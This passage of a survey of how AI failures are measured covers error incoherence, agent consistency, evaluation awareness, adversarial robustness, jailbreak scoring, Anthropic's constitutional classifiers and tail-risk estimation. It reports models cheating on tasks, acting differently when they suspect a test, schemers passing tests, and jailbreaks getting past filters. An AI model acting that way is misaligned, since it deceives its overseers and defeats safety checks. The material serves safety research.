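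Averaging several answers, known as ensembling, worked as theory predicts. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged up to 32 at a time. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number averaged, and bias stayed the same. If the pharmacy averaged 16 proposed orders, System B's error would drop from 68 to 8, while System A's would only drop to 64.25. The pharmacy would have to average the proposals before placing an order. Hägele and colleagues point out that ensembling is impractical for a system acting in the world, because people usually can't reset the world and let it try again.

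### From inconsistent errors to a research priority

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They add that research on reward hacking and goal misspecification becomes relatively more important. This seems odd at first because both cause bias, while the main finding was that variance grows in importance as tasks get longer.

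The paper divides bias into two parts: the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. On its account, the first gap should close and variance should fall as models become more capable, because a capable model learns what it was trained to do. The second gap would remain, because a more capable model would only learn the flawed objective more exactly. Where the objective is poor, this second gap would come to account for most of the error.

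That is a sensible argument, but the experiments give it little support. Hägele and colleagues say their tasks had no meaningful misspecification, so they did not measure the part of bias that their recommendation is about. In their ethics statement, they also draw on the same results to suggest more attention to preventing unpredictable accidents, which would favour ensembling, error correction and fail-safe design. The paper's measurements alone do not show which of these programmes to fund.

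In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the ratio leaves out the size of the error. A model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth is almost perfectly "incoherent" by this measure, yet almost always right. RobertM sees no reason to be reassured that such a model would not pursue goals of its own. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because any wrong goal would differ from one run to the next. That seems right for a given amount of error, but anyone estimating a risk needs to know the amount as well as how it divides between bias and variance.

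RobertM also criticises the paper's emphasis on model size as selective, noting that larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family made more consistent errors in four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of the three main settings show a clear link between intelligence and incoherence. But one of those is the test with specially trained small models, and the other is a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and coherence. The evidence from ordinary language models on ordinary tasks is too mixed to predict much about far more capable ones. Sohl-Dickstein called parts of the original blog post "sloppy" and revised it. In another reply, the team conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing word and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

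RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about deception. RobertM complains that the paper more or less assumes away AI systems that scheme against their developers. Sohl-Dickstein says such a system fits the framework easily as a case of bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome people don't want. This holds only if the researchers observe that outcome. A schemer that behaved well throughout the test would produce no errors to divide into bias and variance.

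The finding on reasoning length may have another explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that a short chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to only a few of the available answers, while a long one can lead to more. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. The comparison of attempts at the same question does not rule this out. The explanation fits multiple choice better than software repair, where longer attempts were also less consistent, but it still weakens any claim about what happens inside the models.

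*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) argues that even the variance has several causes. A model may lose track of an instruction from thousands of words earlier, in which case repeating the instruction just before the decision should help. It may never have looked for the relevant fact, in which case it needs to learn when to stop and check. Or it may have all the facts and weigh them badly, which calls for further training in values. The post proposes trying the first two fixes on the failures that Hägele and colleagues collected and seeing which remain. It predicts that lost instructions will be the main cause, but reports no data.

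The broadest objection is that bias exists only relative to a target, so a classification that depends on bias can be no better than the target. Suppose the pharmacy's manager discovers that demand has risen and the right order is 108 boxes. System A still orders 106 or 110, but its average is now exactly right, so its bias is zero and its error of 4 is all variance. Its error-incoherence jumps from 0.06 to 1, although the system has not changed. System B's error-incoherence falls from 0.94 to 0.64.

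Hägele and colleagues say they need well-defined targets, so they used test answers and automatic software checks. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, argues that their advice therefore doesn't apply to hospitals or banks, where the right answer is often unclear and changes over time. Kinne, who founded a business that sells a method for detecting "epistemic drift", worries mainly about this problem, in which a model stays consistent and passes its checks while its outputs gradually move away from reality. Kinne presents drift as a third kind of failure, but with an up-to-date target it would show up as ordinary bias. It is still a practical concern, because organisations that validate a system once rarely update the target. Kinne's evidence is that 43% of recalls among nearly 1,000 AI medical devices came within a year of authorisation, but this suggests that many devices were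 poor from the start, which is a different problem from drift.

### Agents over repeated runs

Consistency matters more for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using software tools, because a mistake at one step can spoil the later ones. An average success rate doesn't show how consistent an agent is. For example, two coding agents could each succeed in 80% of attempts, with one always completing the same 80 tasks out of 100 and never the other 20, while the other has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first completes 80% of the tasks on all five attempts, and the second only about 33% (0.8⁵), though the second completes nearly every task at least once.

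Some agent benchmarks report the share of tasks that an agent completes on every one of several attempts. This helps distinguish an agent that consistently fails certain tasks from one that fails intermittently, and the two need different remedies. Users of the first can learn which tasks to keep away from it, and its developers can train it on those tasks. Users of the second benefit from rerunning it whenever an automatic check fails. Without such a check, its occasional successes on hard tasks are much less useful, since nobody can tell them from the failures.

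Hägele and colleagues measured this in finer detail using the software repairs in SWE-bench. Each repair comes with automatic tests, and they recorded which tests the agent's code passed on each attempt. Suppose a repair has four tests and an agent always passes three. If it fails the same test every time, all of its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. If it fails one of the four at random each time, its error-incoherence is 0.75. The average score is the same in both cases.

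Agents that took more actions were less consistent. o4-mini started with the highest level of incoherence, while o3-mini started with the lowest but had the steepest rise. The researchers again split the attempts at each task at the median number of actions. The longer attempts were less consistent but had similar average scores, so a developer who looked only at those scores would miss the difference. One natural response is to break long jobs into shorter ones and check the work in between. That may help, but if something else makes long attempts erratic, such as an early misunderstanding that leads to both wandering and errors, shortening them would not fix the cause.

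### When a model suspects a test

All these measurements assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. This assumption is becoming less safe because newer models recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to be the most situationally aware of its recent models. A failure rate measured on such a model may describe only how it behaves when it recognises a test.

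A model can recognise a test without acting on that awareness. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal signals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse than it is, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the measured failure rate.

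In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line only lowered the previous version's rate, Fable 5.1's, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, a measured failure rate depends partly on how the task is worded.

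Tests can also overstate how often models fail. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring substantially improved its results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was false.

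This may explain peralice's result too. The added line revealed that there was a test and that it measured behaviour, and the second detail is a strong hint to a model about to cheat. If so, counting how often models suspect a test is less useful than finding out what they think the test is for.

One remedy is to make the test as similar to real use as possible. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that takes the openings of real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has the new model continue them. In a related study, OpenAI researchers took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had five of the company's models write new final replies. Another model graded the replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, and the researchers compared the resulting rates with their best estimates from actual use. They warn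 that people now use AI differently, so older public conversations may not bring out the same failures, which is a distribution shift between the test and real use.

These methods judge tests by how closely they match the failure rate in real use. To know that rate, developers need monitors that catch failures in deployment. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. It draws on tests the institute ran on models before their release. Developers also have to let failures happen before they can count them. This does little harm in a low-stakes setting, where the same data can be used in the next round of retraining, but it is too dangerous where one failure could be a disaster.

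## Failure as a successful attack

A failure rate measured on ordinary inputs can miss a rare fault. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that if a system fails on one input in a billion, someone who tests it on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An attacker may still find the failing input by searching for it. Researchers who study attacks therefore ask whether an adversary can make a system fail, however rarely it would fail by chance. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classes 13% of 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as robustness work, which it defines by worst-case performance.

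Whether an attack can succeed depends on the adversary's goals, knowledge and abilities. Security researchers call the assumptions about these a threat model. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim that a defence works is often either impossible or trivial to refute. The usual threat model has changed several times since 2017, and the recommended defence has changed with it.

### Small changes to images

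Much of the early work was on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" to a picture. Researchers had found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a classifier give the wrong label, and they came to define a failure as any small, permitted change to an image that alters its label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this definition into a training objective:

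min over θ of E [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

- *x* is an image and *y* is its correct label.
- δ (delta) is the attacker's change to the image, and *S* is the set of permitted changes. In the version they studied, the attacker may alter every pixel, but each only by a small fixed amount.
- θ (theta) stands for the classifier's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse.
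- E is the average over all the images the classifier might meet.

For each image, the attacker chooses the permitted change that does the most damage. The developer then chooses the parameters that keep the average damage as low as possible.

This counting rule takes the worst case for each image, then averages over images. Suppose that for 90 of 100 test images no permitted change alters the label, and for the other ten at least one does. The classifier scores 90%, even if all ten are stop signs. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) criticises the use of the worst case for each image, because it favours defences that protect some images completely over those that protect every image partly. A classifier with one harmful change per image among billions of harmless ones would score 0%, the same as a classifier with no defence. That score is fair if an attacker can find the harmful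 change, but misleading if the danger is dirt on a camera lens, which is unlikely to produce that change.

The objective almost specifies its own mitigation, adversarial training. At each step, an algorithm searches for the most damaging permitted change to each training image, and the classifier learns the right label for the changed image. If the loss fell to nearly zero, no permitted change would fool the classifier. Against the strongest attacks Mądry and colleagues tried, their classifier was right on 89% of handwritten digits but only 46% of small colour photographs. It also needed a much larger network than ordinary classification does. Ziegler and colleagues later applied adversarial training to text.

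A precise limit on the attacker also makes proofs possible. A certified defence guarantees mathematically that no change in the permitted set *S* can alter the label of a particular image. One method, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the majority label. If the majority is large enough, no change below a calculable size can overturn it. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes such principled defences to researchers' understanding of key properties of the problem, such as the limit on changes.

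Most defences were tested but not proven to work, and the tests were often poor. Researchers usually cannot compute the most harmful change to an input exactly, so a weak search for it makes a defence look strong. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that a defence's score against a fixed attacker matters only if that attacker would probably find a failure where one exists. By 2018, three papers had shown that a total of 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. Carlini and colleagues therefore want inventors to test their own defences with attacks designed for those defences, assuming that a real attacker will know how they work.

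### Attackers who ignore the limit

Better testing would not help if the limit on an attacker's changes was unrealistic. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty papers that used roughly the same rules, many citing security as the reason. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes unnoticeable, and found no compelling example. People who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with an obviously altered picture, so pirates don't need to hide their changes. Spammers make their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Even in the literature's favourite example, a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, a vandal could more easily knock the sign over.

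The remedy changes when the attacker is more realistic. An attacker or the wind can knock down a stop sign, so a car has to drive safely when a sign is missing, and a classifier that resists tiny changes to signs does not help with that. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the digit classifier from Mądry's group against larger changes that left every digit readable, and it got every image wrong. They add that an attacker can submit ordinary images until the classifier makes a mistake. Many defences made this easier by raising the error rate on ordinary images.

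Carlini and colleagues accept that resisting small changes does not make a system secure in realistic conditions. They reply that a system that cannot resist even small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, and that a precise problem lets researchers measure progress. This is a good reason to reject defences that fail the small-change test, but not to trust those that pass. Gilmer and colleagues report that the best solutions to the small-change problem did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

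Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both papers, took a position between them. In a separately signed passage of the 2018 paper, he argued that developers should estimate how often attackers will be present. In one comparison, a defended classifier was the better choice only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. Below that, its extra mistakes on ordinary images outweighed the protection. This approach again treats failure as an error rate, measured over a mix of ordinary inputs and attacks. The approach works for a spam filter, whose owner can count the attacks, but not for a new system that nobody has attacked yet.

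### The share of harmful requests answered

Calling a picture a dog is a mistake only if the picture shows something else, so someone attacking an image classifier has to leave the original subject recognisable. Attacks on chatbots have no such natural limit on the input, because instructions for making a weapon are harmful whatever the user typed to get them. Rando and colleagues conclude that there is little hope of principled defences for language models. Developers can still use adversarial training, but mostly against attacks they already know.

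An input that gets past a chatbot's safeguards is called a jailbreak, and red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming results are usually scored by attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that this is the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds, not the share of attacks that succeed, as the name suggests, and that papers allow different numbers of attempts per request. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^*K*, which is 98% for 392 attempts.

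One paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival. The first figure came from the best of 392 answers to each request, and the second came from a single answer. Either way of scoring can be useful, since a persistent attacker will try many times and a casual one may not. But comparing the two figures gives little evidence about which method is better.

Someone also has to decide which answers are harmful, and that is usually another language model. If α is the true share of requests that get a harmful answer, the measured rate will on average be:

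(share of harmful answers the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Suppose two chatbots both give harmful answers to half the requests, and the judge is right about 80% of each chatbot's answers. For the first chatbot, the judge catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second chatbot looks much less safe, although only the judge's mistakes differ.

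The requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' rules. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered.

If failure means answering a harmful request, the obvious remedy is to train the model to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreak studies treat refusal and safety as the same thing. Many automatic judges even count a useless answer as a successful attack, as long as it is not a refusal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitors for Google's models, uses a stricter definition. An attack succeeds only if the monitor misses it and a judge finds the response harmful given the original request, so evading the monitor by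 making the request harmless does not count.

Refusal training alone does not stop determined attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) tested thousands of computer-generated jailbreaks on a version of Anthropic's Claude with this training. About 86% succeeded, though the researchers had first discarded any that failed on a model without safety training. On a sample of prompts people had written to get past a stronger defence, refusal training reduced the success rate only from about 16% to 14%. Adding a filter on the user's input lowered it to 2%, and also filtering the model's output lowered it to 0.5%.

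### One method that works on most requests

Sharma and colleagues designed those filters with a different failure in mind. They worried about non-experts who want to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a person would need detailed, reliable answers to a long series of questions and could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. A trick that extracts one answer is therefore much less dangerous than a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field.

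Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simple model in which each step of a process needs its own answer. Their most successful red-teamer got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If every step had an independent 60% chance of such an answer, the chance of getting all of them would be 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. They call the model illustrative, and its assumption of independence is doubtful. Some of their questions were much easier to get answered than others, and an attacker who fails at one step can try again.

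This definition favours filters over further refusal training, because a filter only has to recognise a forbidden subject, however the user asks about it, and doesn't have to make the model well behaved. Anthropic's developers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They used a language model to write many examples from the list, then altered these in many ways, such as by translating them. They then trained one classifier to check what the user types and another to check the answer as the model writes it, so that the system can stop an answer partway through.

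To test a prototype, they invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. One seemed to, but a programming error had let the model continue briefly after the classifier flagged the text. That would have been a failure of the whole system, though not of the classifier.

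The verdict depends on how many questions a jailbreak must get answered to count as universal. Nine reports got answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail level. Sharma and colleagues respond that many of the best-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to include the expected terms. At full detail, no report got answers to more than five questions. A follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), describes a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on "a majority" of questions. If half-detailed answers count, the nine reports would come close to meeting that definition.

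The prototype was also unusable, because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and its computing costs by 23.7%. It reduced the success rate of the computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. But the thousands of hours of human attacks targeted the prototype, so the first paper had no comparable evidence for a system that a company could deploy.

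A year later, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the older design's two filters with one that reads the answer together with the question, because attacks often worked by making an answer look innocent when read alone. This "exchange" filter took 50% more compute to run, so they had a filter that needs less compute check every exchange first and pass on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, which needs almost no extra compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second filter. The probe's mistakes also overlap less with the second filter's than a separate filter's would, which matters because layers that make the same mistakes add little protection.

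They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Ordinary queries refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange filter | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
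| Two-stage filter | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is the drop in compute. It is much less certain that the final system is more secure, because the evidence is a single vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. A system only as secure as the two-stage filter would show one vulnerability or none in that many queries about half the time, and one as weak as the older design would do so about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the first paper. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

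Failing to find a universal jailbreak does not show that none exists, because the result depends on who was looking and for how long. In about 1,736 hours of attacks, nobody got half-detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. Nobody in the same programme had managed it with the two-stage filter either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

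Cunningham and colleagues report how often attackers succeeded and also how long they needed, since an attack success rate leaves out the attacker's effort. The one vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find. They also checked how much attacks worsen the model's answers. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack on the older design and to 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get worse help, although the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better one could do less damage.

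Whether this counts as progress depends on the definition of failure. Rando and colleagues, some of whom also work at Anthropic, accept that newer models may be harder to attack but argue that worst-case security has "barely improved", since most models still produce harmful text under attack. If a single successful attack counts as failure, they are right, and the expert red-teamers' results support them. But if failure means that a novice can get through a whole weapons project without much effort, the classifiers are a real improvement. Rando and colleagues also warn that outsiders struggle to test complex, secretive layers of defence, so a developer could mistake obscurity for security.

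### How quickly developers can repair a breach

If attackers will always find an attack that works, developers can also judge a defence by how long each new attack keeps working. Gilmer and colleagues distinguished proactive defences, which must withstand attacks nobody has seen yet, from reactive ones, which adapt to current attacks. Spam filters, which are mostly reactive, never become perfect, but their owners can keep updating them.

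In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark that shows a jailbreak defence a few examples of a new attack and then measures how well it blocks further attacks. They favour retraining a guard model, a separate filter, on those examples and on variants that a language model generates from them. This substantially reduced the success of both the attacks the defence had seen and attacks unlike its examples, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. The variants were important because a few real examples do not show the filter what new versions of the attack might look like.

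The benchmark starts once someone has noticed the attack, but in practice noticing may take longer than the repair. Suppose people use a new jailbreak 50 times a day, the developer discovers it after ten days, and retraining takes one more. The jailbreak works 550 times. Halving the retraining time would prevent 25 of those uses, while halving the time to discovery would prevent 250. Under this definition, monitoring is at least as important as the filter. Hendrycks and Mazeika make a similar distinction in general terms, with robustness reducing a system's vulnerability and monitoring reducing its exposure to hazards. Peng and colleagues list real-time detection of jailbreaks among the problems that still need research.

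Sharma and colleagues recommend rapid response and monitoring alongside their classifiers because they expect people to keep finding weaknesses. This combination makes sense for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but it does not work for one that people have already downloaded, because the developer can neither see the attacks nor make anyone install the repair. Retraining a filter also does nothing about answers that attackers already have. If one of the 550 uses in the example supplied the missing step for a weapon, blocking later uses would not undo it.

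## Failure as a single catastrophic event

Christiano's low-stakes setting excludes decisions that could do great damage on their own. For those, many safety papers ask only whether a disaster happened at all. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a proposal from a small nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, calls a behaviour catastrophic if it "must never occur in the real world". Destroying all life on Earth meets that description. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but does not. (Some laws instead set a number of deaths or a sum of money.)

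Ziegler and colleagues also require the system to still do its ordinary job well. Without this second requirement, a system that did nothing would pass.

### How small chances add up

If every use of a system has the same independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that *n* uses all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each use, and each use is independent, it has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million uses. That chance is only about 1% over 10,000 uses, but at least one failure is almost certain over 10 million.

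The chance of at least one failure is roughly equal to the average number of failures, *np*, only when *np* is well below 1. In the first example, *np* is exactly 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbers in a footnote but treats the two quantities as roughly equal.

If each use of a model has a small probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* uses depends almost entirely on the product *np*, so halving the number of uses protects people as much as halving the failure rate. This changes which mitigations look worthwhile. If a developer offers a risky model to a hundred vetted organisations instead of the whole public, its failure rate per use may stay the same, so the restriction would show a large benefit only to someone who counts catastrophes instead of measuring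 that rate. The benefit lasts only as long as the restriction, because uses keep accumulating.

Recovery matters little under this definition, because a system that causes a catastrophe has failed even if the damage is later repaired. Filters that block dangerous actions can prevent failure, but the Alignment Research Center warns that blocking an action could itself be catastrophic if there is no safe alternative. For example, a system landing an aircraft cannot safely refuse to continue.

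### What a clean test record can show

Suppose that someone tests a system *n* times and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were *p*, a record this clean would have a chance of (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately:

*p* = 3/*n*

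If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, though it may not be zero. This estimate uses what statisticians call the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

Suppose a company wants the chance of any catastrophe in a billion uses to stay below 5%. A billion uses is a modest number, since people query language models billions of times a day. The failure rate would have to be below about 0.05 divided by a billion, or one in 20 billion. For 3/*n* to be that small, the company would need 60 billion tests without a catastrophe, or 60 for every planned use. If a test did uncover a catastrophe, the developers would presumably change the system and have to start counting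 again.

The plan still fails under a different statistical approach. Someone who starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely would need about 19 billion tests without a failure before there was a 95% probability, by their estimate, that the next billion uses would also have none.

Even these numbers assume that the tests are independent, that they draw on the same mix of inputs as real use, and that the tester notices every failure. If the tests resemble one another, a billion of them may be no more informative than a thousand. The mix of inputs is especially hard to specify for a language model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) says the mix depends on users, intentions, languages and conversation histories, among other things, and treats it as changing over time.

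For *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI's researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. This let them rule out only kinds that occurred in more than about 0.003% of conversations. The rule of three alone would give a threshold of about 0.0004%, but they assumed that the audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only after it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. A behaviour just below their threshold could still occur 28 times in a million conversations. They also point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the at-least-once formula, its chance of appearing would be about 10%.

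Ordinary testing therefore cannot certify that a widely used system meets this definition of safety. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* notes that safety-critical engineering combines statistical bounds with evidence that does not come from tests. AI researchers have responded by deliberately searching for failures, estimating tail risk (the probability of very rare and very harmful behaviour) from less rare events, and trying to estimate that probability from a model's internals.

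### Searching for failures in a story filter

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues used injuries to fictional characters as a harmless stand-in for catastrophes. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated the chance that the new sentence described a character being injured, and blocked the sentence if that chance was too high. An injury that the classifier let through counted as a catastrophic failure. The classifier had 304 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

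The researchers first trained the classifier on ordinary passages that people had labelled. They then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it on the passages that had fooled it. In the first round, contractors wrote these passages by hand. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased them. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

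Their two proxies for a very low failure rate were the share of injuries that the classifier missed in passages written to fool it, and the time a person needed to find a new passage that fooled it. They also tested each classifier on 100,033 ordinary passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries.

| Measure | Before the attacks | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a new failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
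| Time to find a new failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless ordinary passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training doubled the time it took to find a passage that fooled the classifier. The classifier also caught more of the passages that had fooled earlier versions, and its remaining failures were somewhat milder. In a sample of ten, the worst passage that got past the original classifier implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst that got past the final one only hinted that someone's father had died earlier. However, the training did not reduce the number of injuries the classifier missed in ordinary passages.

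The two results are compatible, partly because the second is weak evidence. Even if the training had halved the true miss rate, reducing the expected number of missed injuries from two to one, the researchers would still have seen two or more about a quarter of the time. A much larger test might have shown a gain. The best and worst of all the versions that Ziegler and colleagues tested differed by one missed injury.

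Neither result comes close to the original aim of avoiding every catastrophe. Two misses in about 100,000 passages is a rate of about 20 in a million, so the system would almost certainly let through a passage containing an injury at least once in a million uses, and someone determined to get one through would need less than an hour.

The classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages because its threshold was very cautious. It blocked any sentence that it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. Adversarial training was not the cause, since the original classifier rejected a similar share. These rejections did little harm here, because the first model could write another sentence, and people judged the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones. They would be a much bigger problem in a service that answers questions, which is why Anthropic's first prototype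 of its weapons filters was unusable.

Attack time also depends on who is attacking. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the stronger classifiers. When the researchers made their own attacks, they used different tricks and found more blatant injuries. If the contractors take twice as long to succeed, that is good evidence of progress against similar attackers, but weak evidence about more inventive ones.

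### Testing where failures are likely

Rare failures are easier to measure if they cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on about 100,000 variants of each of several school maths problems, changing the names and numbers. On one problem about juggling, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, kept getting the same multiplication wrong, and 82% of its failures involved the fraction 2/7.

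This allows importance sampling, which means testing more often where failures are likely and then weighting the results to correct for the extra tests. If one kind of problem makes up 1% of real use but half of the tests, each failure on it counts for only a fiftieth as much. Kim and colleagues wrote a program that learned where failures were concentrated. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate. They also found that two models with more than 99.9% accuracy on the same problem had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a difference that an ordinary benchmark score would not show.

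Failures can also be rare among a model's answers to a single request, because the model may answer differently each time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they collected 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The number of answers collected also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B did better than Qwen2.5-7B with few answers per request, but worse once they collected about a thousand.

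To avoid collecting so many answers, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one according to how likely the original model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than drawing from the original, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The method works only if the unsafe version produces every kind of harmful answer that the original can, and does so reasonably often, so it cannot reveal a failure that both versions almost never produce.

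### Forecasting from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that had not yet happened in testing. They started from each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when someone asks that query once. A query that gets a refusal in a test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand. They then defined three measures of risk over *n* queries:

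- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers each query once. It is the at-least-once formula with a separate probability for each query: 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*).

These measures can rank models differently. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 queries. Model A gives a dangerous answer to one query 90% of the time and never gives one to the other 999. Model B has a 0.5% chance of giving a dangerous answer to each query.

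| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 90% | 0.5% |
| Behaviour frequency, with a threshold of 50% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Aggregate risk | 90% | 99.3% |

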